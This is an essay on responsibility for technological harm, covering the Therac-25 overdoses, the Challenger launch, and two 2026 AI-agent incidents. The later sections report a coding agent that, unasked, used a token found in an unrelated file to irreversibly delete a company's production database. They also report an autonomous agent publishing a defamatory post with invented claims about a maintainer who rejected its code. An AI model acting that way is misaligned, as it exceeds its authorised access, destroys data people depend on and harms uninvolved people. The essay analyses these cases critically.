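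Once the Tyler fault was known, the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. In the meantime, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts, but the letter did not describe the danger. Treatment continued, and the sixth patient received his overdose while AECL and the FDA were still arguing over revisions. AECL's quality assurance manager later said that changes planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented it. Symonds defended the decision not to shut the machines down earlier. He told Rose that telling hospitals to stop using them meant telling patients that they could not have their treatment.

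### Who found the fault

On the evening of the second Tyler overdose, Hager and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, tried to reproduce the error at the console. They entered the prescription repeatedly, for hours by Rose's account, until Malfunction 54 appeared. The error occurred only when the operator typed quickly. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. Only someone who had entered hundreds of prescriptions would naturally type at that pace, which may be why AECL's own tests in March had found nothing.

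If the hospital had dismissed the operator after the first overdose, it would have lost the person whose memory and practised typing exposed the fault.

Hospital physicists then did much of what a regulator or the manufacturer might have been expected to do. They formed a user group in the summer of 1986 and complained at its first meeting that AECL gave them incomplete information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. A clinic in Vancouver had already fitted its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. In March 1987 the users met in Toronto with AECL and the regulators of both countries. They went through all six overdoses and agreed on a list of changes in one day. AECL refused to show them the program's source code and said the computer had too little memory to keep a log.

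The users insisted on a hardware device that would measure each pulse of radiation and cut off the beam if it was too strong. David Judd, the physicist at Yakima, and an AECL representative tested it by disconnecting the other safety mechanisms one at a time and reloading the old software. The device still shut the machine down. A Toronto hospital had fitted a similar device before treating its first patient. Judd's test suggests that AECL could have prevented most, and perhaps all, of the overdoses without finding any programming errors.

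Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book on software safety, that no government held an official investigation. The lawsuits might have served as a substitute, since lawyers can question witnesses under oath. But the Marietta patient's lawyer told Rose that AECL settled when he gave notice that he would question witnesses. The patient received compensation, but the public did not learn who had left out the interlocks or why nobody had followed up on Still's call.

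### Operator error, software bug or management failure

"Operator error" is accurate in that the operator typed the wrong letter, but she then corrected it with a function AECL had provided for correcting mistakes. Leveson and Turner object more generally that the phrase does not distinguish one accident from another, because nearly every factor in an accident is some person's error, including a designer's failure to provide a backup.

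A software bug was certainly involved at Tyler, but the Therac-20 had the same bug and hurt nobody, and removing it would not have prevented the last overdose at Yakima. AECL traced the Yakima overdose to a counter that went up by one on each pass through the program's set-up routine. The program checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. Because the counter could not hold a number above 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. The operator apparently pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming. Leveson and Turner argue that if software errors were the whole cause, the only remedies would be perfect software, which is impossible, or no software at all.

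"Management failure" explains more, because AECL's managers could have done something about all four contributing factors that Leveson and Turner list: poor management with no procedure for following up on incidents, overconfidence in software combined with the removal of interlocks, poor software engineering, and unrealistic risk assessments. But blaming management still leaves out the reporting rules and the hospital's broken equipment. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* similarly argues that blaming the programmer would miss poor maintenance at the hospitals and gaps in what they had to report to the FDA.

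Leveson and Turner reject the idea of a single cause because investigators who believe they have found one fix it and stop looking, as AECL did with the switch at Hamilton, and the other causes remain. The argument is persuasive as a way to prevent accidents, which was their purpose; they say they did not set out to criticise the manufacturer. But it does not settle who should answer to the patients. An accident can have many causes without everyone involved being equally at fault, and a list of "factors" can be as vague about who was responsible as the September 11 report that Thompson criticised. On the evidence here, the AECL managers responsible for the interlocks and for handling complaints most needed to explain themselves. The operator had much less to explain, yet she is one of the few people in the case whose account is on record in detail.

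### Later assessments

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, revisited the same failings and found most of them still common. Radiation overdoses had continued, and in some later cases operators took the blame although they had been unable to see or respond to the error messages. She writes that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in thirty years, a calculated risk figure had helped convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not allow such figures and accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered. One programme cannot prove that banning the figures prevented losses, but it does weaken the claim of engineers who say they cannot make decisions without them. Leveson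 calls the FDA's first response impressive and its later follow-through weak.

Accounts still differ somewhat on how much the screen and its messages mattered. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), by a medical physicist, attributes two deaths to software bugs, a poor user interface, an obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting a serious problem. Leveson and Turner had called the interface "really a side issue". They are right that a clearer message would not have prevented the first exposure in either Tyler case. But it could have prevented the second exposure in March, and a message that plainly warned of a possible overdose might have kept the machine out of use in April.

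### Comparison with AI agents

People who approve an AI agent's work can easily pick up the Tyler operator's habit. The Therac-25 worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and its frequent warnings had almost always been harmless, so the operator had reasonably learned to press "P". A doctor who approves 300 drug orders a shift, nearly all of them correct, has the same reason to stop looking closely. Reports about an agent can also go unconnected, as reports about the Therac-25 did in 1985. Each hospital thought its injured patient was the only one, and only AECL could see the pattern. A developer that sells one agent to hundreds of hospitals is in a similar position and may have a similar reason to keep quiet.

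Hager could reproduce the Tyler fault by typing the same keys at the same speed, and after that AECL could no longer say that an overdose was impossible. Many agent errors are harder to reproduce. An agent built on a language model usually selects its output partly at random, so it might draft an order for 50 milligrams once and for 5 milligrams the next hundred times it reads the same record. An investigator would then be in a position more like that of AECL's engineers at Hamilton, who could not reproduce the overdose, blamed a faulty switch, and sent the machine back into use.

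## Challenger: how a warning was lost between engineers and managers

Unlike the people who ran the Therac-25 at Tyler, the engineers who worked on the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets understood the danger. On the evening before the launch, they advised NASA, the American space agency, to wait. NASA launched on 28 January 1986, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

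In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a rubber seal in the right-hand booster.

### The seal and the cold

Each booster consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the first O-ring into the gap it had to close, but also bent the metal and widened the gap by up to 0.029 inches (0.7 mm) in about six-tenths of a second. The ring, squashed in its groove since assembly, had to spring back fast enough to keep the gap sealed.

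Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold, and the Commission found that a compressed O-ring was five times more responsive at 75°F (24°C) than at 30°F (−1°C). Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had seen the effect in tests in 1985. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 28°F (−2°C). Smoke puffed from it within a second of ignition, and a flame appeared at 58 seconds.

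The second O-ring was supposed to act as a backup. But a 1977 test had shown that pressure opened the joint, while Thiokol had expected pressure to close it. In December 1982 Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, formally listed the seal as a part that had no dependable backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol still believed after this that the second ring would work in nearly all cases.

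### The evening of 27 January

Testimony to the Commission shows that two managers at Marshall understood the same warning differently. After a first telephone call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood believed Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only "questions and issues" and decided not to alert him.

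At 8:45 p.m. a larger group in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a second call. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, described what he had found after the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had leaked past the first ring in two joints, and in one it had blackened the grease around almost a third of the circumference. NASA asked him to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly answered that much less had leaked that time.

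The flight records contained better evidence. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, and those showed no clear pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Others recalled him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He testified that he might have used some of those words, to point out what a 53-degree rule could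 mean for the schedule.

Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for the boosters, then asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the company muted its line for half an hour. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that Jerry Mason, the general manager, began by saying softly, "We have to make a management decision." Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. The two engineers stopped when nobody responded. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four executives made the decision without the engineers.

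Mason remembered the discussion as reasoned. The executives relied on tests in which an O-ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, about three times the damage from the January 1985 launch. Boisjoly thought these tests didn't address the engineers' main fear, which was that a cold ring would not seal in time, however much of it was left.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line, read out a handwritten list of reasons and recommended launching. NASA's managers had questioned the first recommendation closely, but according to Boisjoly they asked nothing about the second. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mulloy testified that he did not know what had happened while the line was muted.

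### What the officials in charge did not know

Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the discussion had ended in favour of launching. Lucas was not in the chain of officials who approved launches, and he did not tell anyone who was.

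Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that NASA would not have launched if they had known. His claim fits Hardy's statement the night before the launch that he would not overrule the contractor, though such a claim is easy to make after an accident.

These officials also didn't know the seal's recent history. In June 1985 engineers inspected a joint at a booster's nozzle and found that the first ring had never sealed and the second had begun to erode. Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", a formal hold on flights until someone has dealt with the problem, and then waived it for six consecutive launches. Aldrich didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

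Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about the teleconference because, in his view, the cold broke no launch rule and managers at his own level could therefore settle the matter. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, objected that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

### Misconduct or drift

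The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". On this reading, a few identifiable people overrode a safety judgement and deserve blame for it. They had heard the engineers' advice and had the power to follow it, so they come much closer to meeting the control and knowledge conditions than anyone in the hospital case.

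The managers could still blame one another. Hardy left the decision to the contractor, Thiokol, which changed its advice after hearing his opinion of it. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him, while Lund said it had made him wonder what he had missed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first shared the Commission's view but later abandoned it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She explains what changed her mind in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She had taken Mulloy's waivers for broken rules, but found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that an extra review had taken place. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, had been astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found them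 on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because NASA required its engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

She calls what went wrong the "normalisation of deviance", in which people inside an organisation gradually come to accept something that outsiders would see as a clear departure from its standards. The Commission's figures illustrate it. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. Engineers later calculated that the damage could reach 0.090 inches and accepted this, because a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. In 1985 the first ring in the nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, and the flights continued.

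An attempt to make the joints safer probably made the damage more frequent. Before each launch, technicians tested the seals with compressed air, and in 1984 they raised the pressure to make the test more reliable. The extra pressure blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. The joints between segments had shown damage or leakage on only one of the first nine flights, but they did on more than half of the flights after the change. Both NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes and kept the higher pressure.

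Vaughan stresses that engineers and managers made these decisions together. Some of the people who later opposed the launch had helped to keep the shuttle flying. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued for a delay the night before the launch. Seven weeks earlier, however, he had asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. His colleague Brian Russell had drafted a request to close it. When Rogers asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

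If Vaughan is right, blame is spread much more widely and thinly than the Commission thought, and anyone who replaced Mason and Mulloy would have had the same habits. But her claim that people followed the rules goes too far in places. The Commission found that Marshall had failed to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, although NASA required it to. Vaughan also plays down a memo of July 1985 in which Boisjoly warned Lund of a "catastrophe", noting that the word was a routine category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. Yet Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which suggests that he was not just using the routine category.

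She is more persuasive about the Commission's choice of witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but only the seven who opposed launching testified. Boisjoly insisted that nobody in the room in Utah spoke in favour of launching. Both accounts may be accurate, since he acknowledged that some colleagues later said they would have supported the decision.

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and Boisjoly was the only one who objected to its argument. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. If the culture at NASA and Thiokol determined what everyone did, Mason has an excuse, and Boisjoly gets no credit for resisting.

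Part of Vaughan's answer is that blaming the managers also excuses too much. In a passage from her book that the journalist John Davies quoted in a 1996 interview with her, she argues that the focus on managers breaking rules "deflected attention" from the years in which engineers and managers together carried on as if nothing was wrong. She also reports that reading her account renewed the participants' sense of responsibility and their wish that they had acted differently, so they evidently did not take her explanation as an excuse.

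This is a good defence of her account of the years before 1986, but it works less well for the half-hour when the line was muted. Four executives had just heard a specific objection to launching in cold far beyond anything the shuttle had experienced, and they excluded the people who had raised it. The culture may explain why excluding them was easy, but the executives could have kept to their first recommendation and waited for warmer weather.

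### Dissent and its limits

One way to keep managers answerable is to rely on engineers to object. The code of ethics of America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life, the engineers must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly endorses a broader principle from 1967, that engineers' responsibility "goes far beyond the building of machines and systems".

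Boisjoly did much of what the code asks. He warned Lund in writing six months before the launch, complained in October that managers were not supporting the team working on the seals, and argued the night before the launch until nobody would answer him. He did not go over his managers' heads, and he told the Commission that managers have a right to hear an engineer's view and then decide. His colleague Bob Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the seals. He admitted that he had said so, but "not to the right people". Another engineer, in an interview Vaughan quotes, thought he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything."

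Boisjoly was still in the room when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, but he said nothing. According to Rogers's summary of Hardy's testimony, Hardy would not have recommended launching if he had known how strongly the engineers were opposed, so Boisjoly might have stopped the launch by speaking up. But he would have had to contradict his own employers in front of their customer, minutes after they had overruled him. He should have to explain his silence, and this seems a good explanation.

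McDonald spoke up again, to Mulloy and Reinartz in person. He said that if something went wrong, he would not want to stand before a board of inquiry and explain why he had told them to launch. They replied that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. They then called Aldrich and did not mention the O-rings.

An objection can also fail because it is too polite. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might damage the orbiter. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought launching was unsafe. At a meeting with NASA, his representative said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly", and NASA's managers did not take this as a no. The Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but called the decision to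 launch in those conditions questionable. The ice did not contribute to the accident.

Thiokol later told Congress that it was proud of the employees who had testified, including Boisjoly. Boisjoly sued the company for $1 billion and NASA for $10 million, partly for lost salary and for what he calls, in *Accountability*, his "ruined career". He thought there had been "zero accountability to date". The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Prize for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility. American law now forbids NASA's contractors to punish employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety to certain officials. This protection may save a dissenter's job without ensuring that anyone acts on the warning.

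An engineer who objects has met their responsibility if the objection is clear and reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Anyone who overrides it must then answer for that decision. At NASA, an objection could be lost before it reached that person. A modest rule might have prevented this. Anyone who reversed a safety recommendation would have to send the original up the chain along with the new one, with the names of those who still disagreed. Aldrich would then have known to ask about the disagreement, even if Boisjoly had said nothing more.

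### Lost caveats and a reversed burden of proof

People decided by telephone and fax to launch Challenger, without autonomous software making the decision. But an organisation that passes an AI agent's work through several approvals can lose a warning in the same way.

| Who passed the message on | Who received it | What the message was |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Thiokol's managers | Do not launch below 53°F |
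| Thiokol's managers, after conferring | NASA's booster managers | The cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive; launch |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Lucas | Thiokol had a concern about the cold, now resolved |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Aldrich | Nothing about the O-rings |

The same thing had happened more slowly a year earlier. In February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that low temperatures made leaks more likely, that the next flight might behave the same way, and that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". Two weeks later, the version presented at NASA's top-level review left out the temperature and kept only "acceptable". One reason given was that the joint had a backup seal, although Marshall itself had classified the backup as unreliable. Vaughan describes day-long arguments at the lowest level of review that had shrunk to "two pages and ten minutes" at the highest. A warning can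 be lost this way without anyone lying, because each summary can be a fair version of the one below it.

The burden of proof also reversed on the night of the teleconference. Contractors normally had to show NASA that a launch was safe. Lund told the Commission that he and his colleagues had instead found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and that he noticed the change only days later. They could not have proved it. Feynman pointed out that five of the joints held even on Challenger, so anyone who had "proved" that all the joints would fail would have been wrong.

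When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Boisjoly argues that under NASA's usual standard, Mulloy's description of the data as inconclusive should have been enough to stop the launch. Instead, it helped justify launching. The hospital's quota has a similar effect. The doctor has time to reject only the orders that are obviously wrong, so in practice the agent's draft stands unless she can quickly show that it shouldn't.

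## What changes when one link in the chain is an AI agent

The Rogers Commission could question each person who had weakened or dropped the warning about Challenger. When one link is an AI agent, investigators can read what it did but may find that no person chose that step. This happened in two incidents in the first half of 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

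The agent was doing a routine task in "staging", a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a credential that did not match and, though no one had asked it to, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had lost every booking made in the previous three months.

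Crane had created the token himself so that PocketOS could add and remove web addresses, and the company had left it in a file the agent could read. He writes that he had no idea the token could also delete data.

Railway decided what the token could do. Crane says that every Railway token gave full access to everything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because, apart from a system for outside apps, the narrower tokens limited where a token worked, not what it could do there. A token for managing live web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete live data.

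Railway also decided how deletion worked. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, but if a program sent the same command directly, the deletion was immediate and permanent, because automated scripts had always worked that way.

The volume's backups were inside the volume, so the agent deleted them too. Railway's documentation mentioned this, and Crane fairly objects that such a copy is hardly a backup. But PocketOS had relied on it, and its next most recent copy was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, though it later recovered all of it.

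PocketOS chose the tool, paid for the most expensive model, and wrote its own safety rules for the project. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands. Crane does not mention anyone watching the agent at the time, and a supervisor would have had nine seconds to react. Nothing in the process required a person to approve the deletion.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the operator out of the story. Abdelwahab's reply focuses on the token's excessive access and the agent's use of an old interface that bypassed newer protections. Crane and Abdelwahab are each mostly right about the other side's mistakes.

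Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the safety rules it said it had broken. He calls this "the agent on the record". The list is a reasonable guide to what a careful engineer would have checked, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since a language model will generate a plausible explanation for almost anything. One of the rules banned destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and did not clearly apply because the agent had deleted the volume without using git. Crane concludes that written rules are only advisory, and that the systems receiving an agent's commands have to enforce the limits.

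### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires that a human understand any new code. The agent searched the internet for information about Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. He describes the post, which presented some invented details as fact, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

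For six days, nobody knew whose agent it was. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the deployer as both unknown and MJ Rathbun, which is the agent itself. The owner then came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh reproduced on The Shamblog. The owner had set up the agent as a "social experiment" using OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on a computer with little supervision. They had told it to fix bugs in scientific software and blog often about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

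The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. They said that afterwards they told the agent only that it "should act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for six more days.

The owner's denial is plausible. An activity log on The Shamblog shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without the owner's direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an agent.

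The agent's personality came from a text file that it read at the start of each session. The file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit the file, and in a passage quoted on Hacker News, its owner said they could not tell when some of the combative lines had appeared. The owner was both the operator, as Shambaugh calls them, and the deployer, and no manager had set them a quota.

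A second AI fabrication followed within days, when the technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, since readers knew whom to complain to and the site had a reputation to protect.

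He had no such way to reach the agent's owner. He says in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026) that finding them would take a subpoena to GitHub, which hosted the code, for an email address, and then another to the email provider. He also doubts that the post was libellous, so a court might not have helped even if he had found them.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

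Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines able to learn would cause harms for which nobody could justly answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, written or understood, that describes how it will behave. The manual passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.
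3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it. No manual can describe its future behaviour, so neither the maker nor the user can predict it.
4. The machine's mistakes are not always defects. Anything that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so a bad outcome does not prove that the maker built it badly.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.
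6. Society will not give up such machines, so the gap will persist and widen.

One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns when and where people need it. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory, and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that day.

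Matthias anticipates two replies. One is that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as "a different point". The other is that a human expert could check everything a machine does. He thinks this would defeat the machines' purpose, because people build them for places where no expert is available.

His second premise is, if anything, more convincing now than it was in 2004. Nobody could write a manual listing what a coding agent will do when it encounters a mismatched credential. Crane had Cursor's documentation and his own rules, but he couldn't predict the deletion from either.

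The third premise fits PocketOS less well. A model like Claude Opus 4.6 learns before release, and its internal settings normally stay fixed while customers use it. The Matplotlib agent comes closer to what Matthias had in mind, since it could rewrite its own personality. But he worried about neural networks because nobody can read what they have learned, and this agent's personality was in a plain English file that its owner could have opened at any time.

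### Unforeseeable or only unforeseen

Whether anyone could have foreseen the PocketOS deletion depends on how precisely one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would choose that token and that volume on that Friday, but agents had deleted live data before. Software blogger Vanlightly recounts two earlier cases. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze, when he had told it not to touch anything, and Google's Gemini agent deleted another user's files. Herb Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears of similar losses from people at many companies.

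Crane lists other cases involving Cursor. In one, in December 2025, he says the company admitted a "critical bug" after an agent ignored an instruction to stop. He uses these cases as evidence against Cursor, but its customers could have read the public reports too.

Railway had clearly foreseen accidental deletions, because its website already gave people 48 hours to undo them. Within days of the incident, it extended the same 48 hours to deletions made by programs. It would be hard to argue that nobody could have thought of this precaution earlier.

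The Matplotlib case is less clear. Shambaugh believes the attack was the first of its kind, so the owner had no earlier case to learn from. But the agent had instructions to publish often, hold strong opinions and never back down, and the owner kept telling it to answer critics without checking first. The owner should have expected it to publish something unfair about somebody eventually. Shambaugh told Weiss that the agent had not gone "that far outside the rails".

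The owner has a better excuse if the agent added the combative lines to the file. But in that case the owner didn't know what the file said because they hadn't looked. Holly Smith's idea of a benighting act, an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant, covers that kind of ignorance. The epileptic driver in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, who could have decided not to drive, is a close parallel.

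Matthias set aside his critics' best point, which is that a person who cannot control what a machine does may still control whether to use it, what it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. This does not eliminate the responsibility gap. If a careful deployer limits an agent's access, tests it and watches it, and it still causes a type of harm that nobody had imagined, Matthias would be right that nobody deserves blame. But that type of harm will not be new the next time if whoever learns of the first case tells others about it, which AECL failed to do with the Therac-25.

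### Too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener takes the opposite view to Matthias. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he argues that harm caused by AI produces "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible and the difficulty is dealing with them all.

Kiener begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would find the driver callous if he shrugged and called it bad luck. The parents are entitled to ask what happened and what care he took, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener concludes that answerability is strict, as Baum and colleagues also hold. In his view, it applies to anyone who caused a harm and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

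Kiener's argument for this draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and now that he has failed, answering to the victim's parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener considers this the best explanation he can find of what the driver owes, but admits that it is not a "knockdown argument".

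Kiener (2023) then replaces the driver with an autonomous vehicle. Software engineers wrote its algorithms, testers simulated unusual conditions, compliance officers checked it against standards, designers decided how it would alert its users, and the users relied on it. An abstract for the paper also includes collectives, which would bring in companies.

The PocketOS case fits this description well. Crane, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic each made a necessary contribution to the deletion, and each arguably had a duty to guard against the loss of customers' data. The rental firms could reasonably ask all four for an explanation.

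Kiener answers only half of Matthias's argument. Matthias says that to be responsible is either to owe an explanation or to be a fitting target for reactions such as resentment. Kiener shows how someone can owe an explanation for a harm that nobody could foresee, but he explicitly sets blame aside. There could be an abundance of people who owe an explanation and still nobody at fault, though the victim expects to find someone who is.

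Having many answerable people also helps little if the victim cannot reach them. The owner of the Matplotlib agent plainly meets Kiener's two conditions, and even apologised, as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." But the owner was anonymous, so Shambaugh could not make them explain the six days.

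### Many hands again, or a new kind of group

The philosopher Joan Llorca Albareda argues that the responsibility gap is not a separate problem. If an AI system is only a tool, the difficulty is finding who is responsible among the many people who made and used it, which is the old problem of many hands. If it is more like an agent, it acts together with people, and the question becomes whether a group can be responsible.

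The PocketOS incident supports the first half of this. One person doing every job in the chain would have known that the token could delete live data, that deleting that data would also delete the backups, and that agents sometimes ignore their instructions. That person would not have left the token where an agent could find it. Instead, this knowledge was divided among several companies.

The Matplotlib case is harder to explain as a problem of many hands. Other people wrote the software and the models, but one person set up the agent, gave it accounts and told it not to ask for guidance. If that person had been careful and nobody could have foreseen the attack, nobody would have been to blame, and the number of people involved would have had little to do with it. Llorca Albareda's claim therefore seems right about most real incidents but too strong as a general rule.

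The second half leads to a proposal to hold a mixed group of people and AI agents responsible as a unit. This has some appeal for a hospital, where doctors, pharmacists and an agent work under the same management for the same purpose. But the hospital can already answer for harm and pay for it as an organisation, and the agent can do neither. The proposal suits PocketOS less well, because groups that can sensibly bear responsibility usually have some way of making decisions together, such as a board or a vote. Crane's company and its suppliers had only contracts and software connections. If a court held them all responsible as one group, it would still have to decide which company should pay.

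Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, worries that many small actions, each harmless in itself, can add up to a serious harm, and that responsibility then "evaporates" because no single action was wrong. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), he proposes to start by holding everyone in the network fully responsible, whatever they intended, and to let people rebut this by showing that they were not involved. He wants to give the whole network a reason to improve, more than to find anyone guilty. That could work for companies that can change their products and insure themselves. It would be harsh on an employee who had no say in the design, unless being responsible in this sense meant little more than having to give an explanation.

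### Supply chains

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that the picture of many hands building one product is out of date. Companies now assemble AI systems from services that other companies run, and these services stay connected while the product is in use. Each company can usually see its immediate suppliers and customers but not much further, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon".

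The accounts by Crane and Abdelwahab suggest roughly this division at PocketOS:

| Company | What it could see | What it could not see or did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How its model behaved in tests | PocketOS's files and what the token could do |
| Cursor | Its own instructions to the model and its own guardrails | That a token in an unrelated file gave access to live data |
| Railway | A valid token and a delete command | That no person had asked for the deletion |
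| PocketOS | Its own files, safety rules and customers | That the token could delete data |

No company had full information, but at least three could have prevented the loss anyway. Railway could have delayed the deletion, Cursor could have blocked the command, and PocketOS could have kept the agent from accessing the token.

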